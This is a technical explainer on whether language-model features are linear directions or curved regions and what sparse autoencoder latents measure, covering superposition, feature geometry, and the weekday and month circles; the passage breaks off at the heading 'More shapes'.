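# Are neural network features directions or regions, and what do sparse autoencoder latents measure?

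## Background: activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that state into parts a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It assumes that each concept has its own direction in the space of internal states, and that the state extends further along that direction when more of the concept is present. Some researchers hold instead that many concepts have a different shape, such as a curve or a bounded region, and that the location of the state carries the information. The numbers an SAE produces mean different things under the two views.

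### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and several thousand in larger models. With these numbers as coordinates, an activation is a point, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point, in activation space, which has one dimension per number. Lengths, angles and sums work there as they do in two dimensions. The main difference is that a high-dimensional space has far more room for arrows that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

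The idea that a direction can stand for a concept goes back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for single words. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as if one arrow marked the difference in gender wherever it started. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this intuition into a definition. A representation is linear if every feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$, and an activation in which several features are present with values $a_1, a_2, \dots$ is the sum

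$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots$$

The definition covers only the step from features to activations. A feature such as "this sentence is sarcastic" may depend on the input's words in a very complicated way and still simply add a vector to the activation.

Elhage and colleagues gave several reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature that has a direction in one step, by taking a dot product (multiplying matching entries of two lists, then adding the results). Recovering a feature stored in another form would take more than one layer.

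In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, in whatever form. This is looser than the definition in "Toy Models of Superposition", which loosely describes a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper acknowledges that its definition is slightly circular. It treats "any function of the input" as too broad and "any property a human understands" as too narrow, since a network may find useful properties that people have not noticed.

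### Superposition

In some layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. These coordinates are the neurons. Neurons often do not seem to represent a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

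Elhage and colleagues worked out the superposition explanation in detail. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. A network could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions. These features would interfere with one another, because when one is present, the dot product with another's direction gives a small false reading. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, these false readings seldom add up and interference stays low.

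"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates superposition with a small network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

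A regular pentagon makes the interference easy to compute. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 produces a false reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ on each neighbour. It also produces a reading of −0.81 on each of the other two directions, but a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these. If two features that are not neighbours are present together, each with value 1, their arrows mostly cancel, leaving a reading of 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. The scheme therefore works only if such features rarely occur together.

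Researchers now dispute how common this is in real networks. Bricken and colleagues had found that networks trained to have no superposition still developed polysemantic neurons, so superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemanticity. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread its original examples, and estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents.

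*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), reports how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Larger models mostly needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as models grew, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This evidence bears on how much we need a second network, such as an SAE, to interpret a language model, but not on how to interpret existing SAEs. A concept could also lie along a curve whether or not single neurons are interpretable.

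### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. Someone who has only the activations must then find the directions and the amounts together, a problem known in mathematics as dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximate way to do it. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$:

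$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

Each row $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ works as a template. The encoder takes its dot product with $x$, adds a bias $b_i$, and replaces a negative result with zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each unit of this network is called a latent. Latent $i$ has a value $z_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is a vector of length 1. The template $w_i$ determines when the latent is active, and $d_i$ determines what it adds to the reconstruction. These two vectors can point in different directions.

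Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' values and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The length of $d_i$ is fixed because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate. Neither term measures meaning or what the language model later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues considered it an advantage that the loss ignores later use, because effects on the model's output can then serve as an independent check.

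*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule under which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder then trains on reconstruction error alone. TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance and avoids the distortion caused by the penalty, which pulls every positive value towards zero.

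In a small example with invented numbers, activation space has two dimensions, the SAE has three latents, the decoder bias is zero and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Latent | Template $w_i$ | Bias $b_i$ | Decoder direction $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | −20 | (0.6, 0.8) |

For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1, then −6 + 4 = −2, then 9 + 16 − 20 = 5. The ReLU leaves $z = (0, 0, 5)$, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This reconstruction is exact, so the loss consists only of the sparsity penalty, 0.5. Values of 3 and 4 on the first two latents would also reconstruct the activation exactly, but with a penalty of 0.7. The sparsity term therefore favours the description with one latent, but we can't tell from this activation alone whether that description is the true one.

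For the activation (4, 3), the values are 1, 0 and 4. The reconstruction is (3.4, 3.2), with a squared error of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.5.

The method became prominent through two papers from the AI company Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. They argued that the typical latent is interpretable. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use.

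In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to neuroscience and to security flaws in code. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65 percent of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

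Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year away from the long-term project of decomposing whole models into components and towards work with nearer-term uses in AI safety.

Both Anthropic papers call the units of an SAE "features", which implies that the SAE has found what the network uses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "feature" for a concept that the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode one.

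### Three questions inside "discrete or continuous"

People arguing about whether features are discrete or continuous often conflate three questions. One is how many dimensions a feature has. For example, if the days of the week are placed in order on a line, Monday and Sunday end up furthest apart, even though they are neighbours. Placing the days around a circle keeps them adjacent, but this takes two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in two language models.

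Their definition lets a feature be a list of several numbers, but the feature counts as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation and shift of the axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be statistically independent, in which case they count as two features. Breeds of dog might also split into separate features, since a dog of one breed is not also of another.

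A feature can be linear even if it has several dimensions. Having several dimensions was long confused with being non-linear, but Chris Olah separated the two ideas in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A two-dimensional feature whose values form a circle can meet both conditions.

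A feature's value may be on/off or graded. A network might record only whether a text mentions hot weather, with a value of 1 or 0, or it might record how hot the weather is. In the simplest model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), each feature is 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and a single latent can capture it completely. Whether a feature is graded does not determine how many dimensions it needs. Temperature varies continuously but might need only a line, while the day of the week has only seven values but seems to need a plane.

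A direction may have the same meaning throughout activation space or only in part of it. For example, lightness has a global direction if adding the same vector to the activation for navy or for lemon yellow gives a lighter shade of that colour. If the two colours need different vectors, each vector means "lighter" only near the activation for its own colour.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on the local answer. The method describes an activation by the region it falls in and by its offset from the region's centre, along a few directions that the method uses only within that region. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, one region contains uses of the token "National", and its directions separate those uses by context.

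The design of a single latent fixes the answers to all three questions. The latent has one direction, which is the same wherever it fires, and its value can be any non-negative number. A group of latents can together describe a plane or a curve that none of them describes alone.

### Two readings of a latent's value

People usually read a latent's value as the strength of a concept. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to physics-informed neural networks, argues that because every decoder direction has length 1, the value carries all the information about scale, so a larger value means the direction is more strongly present. This holds for the reconstruction by definition. Inferring that a concept is also more strongly present requires a further assumption, which SAE users usually want to make.

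On the other reading, the value measures how close the activation is to some place in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes latents that act as local detectors, each responding to one stretch of a curved set of activations. If such a latent responds most to Wednesday and weakly to Tuesday, its low value on Tuesday would mean that the activation is a little way round the circle of weekday activations from Wednesday, not that the text has less to do with weekdays. Templeton and colleagues had allowed for both readings, suggesting that a weak value might reflect either lower confidence that a concept is present or a greater distance from its central examples.

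The encoder's own formula shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Before the ReLU, the value of a latent is

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = \|w_i\| \, \|x\| \cos\theta + b_i$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the template and the activation. The value therefore rises when the activation gets longer and also when it turns towards the template. Latent 3 in the example above has the value 5 at (3, 4). It has the value 4 at (4, 3), an activation of the same length turned by about 16 degrees. But it also has the value 4 at (2.88, 3.84), which points in exactly the original direction and is 4 percent shorter.

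If all the activations in the data have length 5, latent 3 detects an arc, since it is active only within about 37 degrees of its own direction. If the activations all lie along that direction and differ in length, the same latent measures their strength, starting at length 4. The weights are identical in both cases, so which description applies depends on how the activations vary.

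## The sparse-sum account and the argument that it leaves out arrangement

Reading a latent's value as the strength of a concept assumes a theory of what activations are made of. On the sparse-sum account, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, and a list of which directions are present and how strongly describes it fully. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) list the assumptions that motivate SAEs: the network computes many features, each feature has a single direction, the features' contributions add up, and only a small share of them are present at once.

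In the sparse-sum account, a feature adds the same vector to the activation whatever else is present. If sarcasm has a direction, the activations for a sarcastic film review and a sarcastic weather report both include that vector, and the rest of each activation is the same as it would be without the sarcasm. Scaling up the vector represents more sarcasm, never a different concept. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah calls these two conditions for a linear representation "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling".

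Olah also argued that if a feature with several dimensions scales, each ray from the origin has the same meaning along its whole length, so only a change of direction can change the meaning. If the weekdays lie on a circle around the origin, moving outwards along Tuesday's ray represents Tuesday more strongly, while turning towards another ray can lead to Wednesday. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. If features did not add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

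### Weak and strong forms

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, separated two claims about how much of a network the account covers. People often make both claims in the same words. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Each new latent for a bridge or a language adds support for the weak form, but even a long list of such latents is little evidence about what the method has missed.

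Smith also identified monosemanticity, the separate assumption that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. A network could satisfy the strong form and still violate this assumption. Smith's example is the counter in a program's loop, which has a simple, exact role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A direction that held such a counter would look meaningless to someone who inspected only the texts that activate it.

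If the strong form and monosemanticity both hold, a large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the model. Some AI safety proposals depend on this, since they involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. Smith's main objection is that a system can behave as if it knew something without representing it anywhere. For example, when the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move because a deep search favoured it, there may be no internal variable that holds the reason. The example shows that the strong form could fail, but it is weaker evidence that the strong form does fail in language models. AlphaZero's search is an explicit procedure, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

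In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith's reason was a regress argument. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature does the understanding. I think this is a good argument against treating a catalogue of features as an explanation of how a model works, but it doesn't count against the more modest claim that activations are sums of directions.

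### Where the directions should lie

The sum alone doesn't determine where the directions are, because any set of vectors can be scaled and added. The prediction about their arrangement comes from the superposition hypothesis, which treats overlaps between directions as a drawback of having more features than dimensions.

In a space with many dimensions, the cosines between feature directions (their dot products, when the directions have length 1) should therefore be small. For random directions in $n$ dimensions they are typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. The cosines should also be uninformative because, as Scherlis pointed out in a review of the argument described below, it shouldn't matter which features overlap if they overlap only for lack of space.

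SAE latents don't look like this. Both of the large Anthropic studies found that related latents point in similar directions. Li and colleagues tested this on an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b. They grouped the latents by how often they were active in the same 256-token block of text, without using the directions, and then checked whether the latents in each group were also close together in space. They were, far more than expected by chance. Two tests gave results 954 and 74 standard deviations from those for shuffled groups or random directions. When they used two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose.

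These figures rule out random placement, but they don't measure how much of the placement is meaningful. In the same paper, researchers looked for finer structure, such as parallelograms in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen", and at first found mostly noise. The parallelograms in the model's own activations became much clearer after the researchers removed directions unrelated to meaning, one of which mainly tracked word length.

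### The rebuilding test

Smith doubted that the catalogue of features could ever be complete. Jake Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that even a complete catalogue would leave something out.

The argument starts from the premise that someone who understands an activation space should be able to explain it well enough for a listener to build a working equivalent from the explanation alone. An SAE user might give the listener a list of 100 million features, each described in words, and say that every activation is a sum of the vectors for the features related to the input. The user would add that any nearly orthogonal set of vectors will do.

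To set aside the usual complaints about SAEs, Mendel assumes that the reconstruction is perfect, every feature has one meaning, and the descriptions specify exactly when each feature is active. The listener's copy then contains the right features, active on the right inputs, but in the wrong places. Mendel claims that this copy holds much less relevant information than the original and that a model could make less use of it. Sending the SAE's decoder matrix would fix the placement, but it would break the rules of the test because nobody understands what that matrix contains. Sending the language model's weights would break them for the same reason.

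The arrangement of feature directions matters to the computation only if later layers use it, for example by treating neighbouring directions alike. If later layers instead read each feature separately, they could work just as well with the copy after their weights were adjusted to the new directions. Mendel's evidence is mostly about where directions lie, so the claim that the model uses their arrangement is an inference.

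### Seven weekdays in two arrangements

The best-known evidence is the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found. Mendel stresses that the order of the days is more interesting than their similarity or the fact that they share a plane.

In an idealised version, seven directions of length 1 are spaced at equal angles around a circle, one for each day in calendar order. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62. The cosine is −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart. The same seven directions can instead be assigned to the days in alphabetical order: Friday, Monday, Saturday, Sunday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday.

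| Day | Cosine with Monday, calendar order | Cosine with Monday, alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Friday | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.22 |

Both columns contain the same six numbers, and the same is true for the other six days. In either arrangement, the squared cosines for each day add up to 2.5. A theory based only on how much each feature interferes with the rest, and not on which features it interferes with, therefore can't distinguish the two circles.

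The two orderings have the same list of features with the same values, but they differ in what one can do with them. In calendar order, turning the plane by 51.4 degrees takes every day to the next one, so a single matrix computes "tomorrow". In alphabetical order, getting from Monday to Tuesday takes a turn of four places and from Tuesday to Wednesday a turn of one, so no single matrix works for all seven days.

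### Feature splitting

Mendel gives two more pieces of evidence that the weekdays are not an isolated case. The first comes from maps of feature directions that researchers draw with UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional points on a page while trying to keep neighbours together. These maps have a great deal of structure, but they should be shapeless if feature descriptions captured everything important.

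The other is feature splitting. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, and the directions of these narrower latents tend to be close together. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has several for different breeds. Researchers can arrange the latents in a tree by linking the broad latents of small SAEs to the narrow latents of larger ones.

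An example from Smith shows that splitting can occur even when the sparse-sum account is true. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with six features: red, blue, green, circle, triangle and square. A large SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, because these give a lower sparsity penalty. If the six features have directions of length 1 at right angles, a red circle is the sum of two of them. Separate "red" and "circle" latents reconstruct it with values of 1 each, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "red circle" latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs it with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

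The arrangement of the nine directions then reflects which attributes they share. "Red circle" has a cosine of 0.5 with "red square", because both are red, and 0 with "blue square". Someone who knew only the nine descriptions and chose the directions at random would lose the component that the red directions share. A neuron that responds to that component would respond to a red hexagon the first time one appeared, whereas with random directions nothing would connect the hexagon to other red things.

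In this example, the arrangement suggests a better catalogue, with six entries instead of nine, and the sparse-sum account still holds. According to Li and colleagues, Bussmann and colleagues pursued this idea by using a second level of SAEs to look for more basic directions inside SAE latents. The same approach works less well for the weekday circle. Two coordinates describe the circle more briefly than seven directions do, but both can be negative and at least one is always nonzero when a weekday is present, so they behave less like concepts that are present or absent.

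Maps and splitting are also limited as evidence because both describe latents, and an SAE's latents reflect its design as well as the network. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that an SAE's built-in assumptions bias it towards detecting only some of the concepts in a model's activations. A tree of latents could come partly from training SAEs of different sizes.

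### Why SAEs might work anyway

Mendel uses a thought experiment to explain why SAEs find so many sensible latents even if the account leaves so much out. In it, every sentence on the internet is a point in a space, and the distance between two points is the difference in meaning between the sentences. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. The points would form clusters that a clustering method could find and people could easily label. But the space was built from distances, and the clusters result only from what people write about.

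If training an SAE resembles clustering, interpretable latents could likewise be a by-product of another structure. Mendel concedes that activation spaces aren't really semantic spaces of this kind, and that the argument is strongest for SAEs with imperfect reconstruction and loose descriptions of their latents. As SAEs perform better, fewer rival theories could explain their performance.

Later tests suggest that good scores on the usual metrics are poor evidence for feature directions, although such directions may still exist. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, common quality metrics and automatic explanations were too similar to those for trained models to tell the two apart. *Sanity Checks for Sparse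 Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts kept at random values matched fully trained ones on all the standard metrics.

Mendel described three possible outcomes of the search for a better theory. First, there might be no general theory, only separate explanations for structures such as a circle or a tetrahedron. Second, superposition might be supplemented with a general theory of where feature vectors go. The tree built from feature splitting is an early candidate for that theory, although it's hard to see how a tree could account for a circle. Third, a new theory might replace superposition and also explain the success of SAEs. Mendel gave this last outcome substantial probability.

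### Two objections

Mendel allows a more sophisticated imaginary SAE user to specify the correlations between features as well. Scherlis, who otherwise agrees with the post, objects that this concedes the whole argument, because the full table of cosines between directions determines the directions up to a rotation of the entire space. In the weekday example, the listener could learn from the table that Monday is next to Tuesday and rebuild the circle in calendar order.

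The reply is that such a table is not an explanation. For 100 million features, it has about $5 \times 10^{15}$ entries. The decoder matrix it was meant to explain has about $4 \times 10^{11}$ for a model with 4,096 dimensions, so the table has about 12,000 times as many entries. Mendel was unsure whether a person can understand a large correlation matrix.

"Correlation" here can also mean either the cosine between two feature directions, which is a property of the network's geometry, or how often two features occur together in the text. If a simple rule predicted the cosines from how often features occur together, that rule and some facts about language would explain the placement of the directions.

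The other objection is that ordered arrangements may be rare. A researcher on the weekday study replied to Mendel that they had grouped SAE latents by the cosines between decoder directions, then checked plots of each group by eye. Among 500 groups from GPT-2 Small, about a dozen seemed possibly interesting, including years, sums of money, and "up" against "down". Among about 2,000 groups from the larger Mistral-7B, only the weekdays and the months were clearly interesting. The researcher concluded that interesting geometry didn't seem to be ubiquitous, at least for those models and that method, but agreed that the picture of independent, nearly orthogonal features is wrong.

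The search could easily have missed things. Flat plots make it easier to spot shapes that fit in a plane, and Mendel had already warned that researchers found circles partly because circles are easy to see and were familiar from work on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Grouping by cosine may also break up the shapes the researchers were looking for. On the idealised circle, Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, so the days might not end up in one group unless they also share a common component. The researchers also tried grouping latents by how often they were active together, but this didn't produce interesting groups as cosines did. Still, they found only two clear cases in 2,000, which counts against the idea that neat, low-dimensional shapes are everywhere. Looser kinds of arrangement, like the neighbourhoods on feature maps, are much easier to find.

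### How correlated features arrange themselves

Researchers have since made progress on the rule that leads from text to geometry. The toy models behind the superposition hypothesis mostly used features that occur independently, but real features don't. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words present in chunks of Wikipedia text, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary. Each word counts as a known feature, and the words occur together as they do in real text.

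In these autoencoders, the reconstructed value of feature $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the direction for that word. The sum in the middle is the interference. On the standard view it is noise, which the network keeps small and removes with the ReLU and a negative bias. But if "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a positive dot product between them makes each word evidence for the other, and the interference helps.

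This distinguishes the two circles of weekdays, even though their total interference is the same. If neighbouring days tend to appear in the same texts, then in calendar order Monday's presence adds 0.62 to the reading for Tuesday, which is often correct. In alphabetical order it subtracts 0.90, so the interference is useful only in calendar order.

A network that projects the data onto its $m$ main directions of variation also needs smaller weights than one that filters out interference. To filter out interference, a network needs a direction of about length 1 for each feature it represents, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. With the projection, they add up to only $m$. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

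How the network arranges features depends on how many dimensions it has. For 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, Prieto and colleagues found that an autoencoder with fewer than 6 dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it used pairs of opposite directions, as in the older toy models, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. Similarly, in the Wikipedia autoencoders, words clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions and less so at 800, but weight decay brought the clusters back. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with.

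Both mechanisms can operate in the same network, and even on the same word. The word "Beatles" was almost impossible to recover when it appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81 percent of the test samples that contained it. In an 800-dimensional autoencoder, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. So even where correlations shape the geometry, the older view that interference must be filtered out still applies to many features.

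Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically. They worked with word embeddings, whose geometry follows from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together, compared with chance. Suppose that for months this number depends only on how far apart the months are in the year. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in any such table are sine and cosine waves, and each wave becomes a pair of coordinates in the embedding. For month $t$, the slowest wave gives

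$$\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\big(\cos(2\pi t/12),\ \sin(2\pi t/12)\big)$$

up to a constant factor, where $\lambda_1$ is the strength of that wave in the table. These points form a circle in calendar order. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions.

Assuming symmetry also shortens the explanation the listener needs, because the 66 pairs of months have only six possible distances. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found that one average per distance predicted the co-occurrence figures with an $R^2$ of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. Their predicted positions for the months matched the learned embeddings with an average cosine of 0.96. When they shuffled the names of the months, a real counterpart to the alphabetical week, the match fell to 0.35.

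Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries. Transposing Bach's chorales or turning their chords upside down roughly preserves which chords occur near one another. The theory therefore predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. These predictions matched embeddings of the 24 chords with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences of one month with another from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order (they excluded "May", which is also a verb). The information comes from other words, such as "ski", which goes with December, and "beach", which goes with August. A month's position therefore reflects its relations to a large part of the vocabulary, and one hidden variable, the time of year, summarises those relations.

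For the calendar months, something like Mendel's second outcome seems to be coming true, with superposition staying and a theory of placement supplementing it. But the theory's proofs concern word embeddings, and although its predictions match the geometry of several language models, it doesn't explain how those models adjust a word's representation to its context. According to Karkada and colleagues, it also doesn't explain hierarchical concepts, which feature splitting seems to involve. Claims about such geometry need careful controls. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues showed in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data can give results similar to those of a prominent 2025 paper on how language models represent concepts.

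Correlations can't explain every ordered arrangement either. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction of one US city from another, using data in which no pair of cities appeared twice, so the data had no correlations between cities. The network still arranged the cities as a map. A linear readout fitted on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions and replaced everything else with its average, and to 22 percent when they removed only the coordinate directions.

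Prieto and colleagues call such coordinates value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which record whether something is there. The network represents two quantities, latitude and longitude, and the map appears when someone plots the cities by them, so there is no need to explain why a thousand separate city features form a map. Both quantities are linear, so features still add, but neither quantity is sparse, because every city has a latitude and a longitude. The weekdays in a language model could belong to either type, because some days appear together in text more often than others and a model also has to compute which day comes three days after Friday.

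## Curved sets of activations and where they come from

Engels and colleagues reported the weekday circle in a study first posted in May 2024. Researchers had already found circles in small networks trained on modular addition, but had only hints of them in language models. Engels and colleagues defined when several dimensions belong to one feature and developed a way to search for such features. Since then, others have reported more shapes, compared rival shapes for the same concept, and worked out why the shapes form.

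### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set. Running the function on a large body of text gives a cloud of points. The feature is irreducible, or truly multi-dimensional, unless some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways. Either the groups are independent:

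$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Or the cloud is a mixture of two parts that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

$$p(a, b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,p_2(a, b)$$

Here $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero, which happens for a share $w$ of the points.

A set of points spread around a whole circle is irreducible. If the first coordinate is close to its maximum, the second must be close to zero, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. No straight line contains more than two of the points. A round, bell-shaped cloud in the same plane is reducible, because its two coordinates are independent.

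The days of the week are a harder case if each day is a single exact point. A line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the seven points, so the strict definition classifies the set as a mixture. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is, using two indices. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between two groups of the feature's coordinates under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that both indices are purely statistical and don't depend on what the model does with the feature.

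### Finding and testing the circles

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents by cosine similarity because they expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions. They reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which points vary most.

In GPT-2 Small, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century were first picked out by eye. A score combining the two indices ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked intensity, and the circle grew wider as intensity rose, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

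To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

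Engels and colleagues measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the model now scores the new answer higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the effect averaged −2.58 for a plane fitted to the weekday prompts and −2.01 for the plane found with the SAE. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had almost no effect, averaging 0.03, while the SAE's plane averaged −2.32. They suggest that the SAE may have found a truer version of the feature, although this comparison covers only one task in one model.

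The intervention shows that the plane contains enough information to determine the day. It doesn't show that later layers use the order of the days or compute with the angle, since they could treat the seven positions as unrelated labels.

### More shapes

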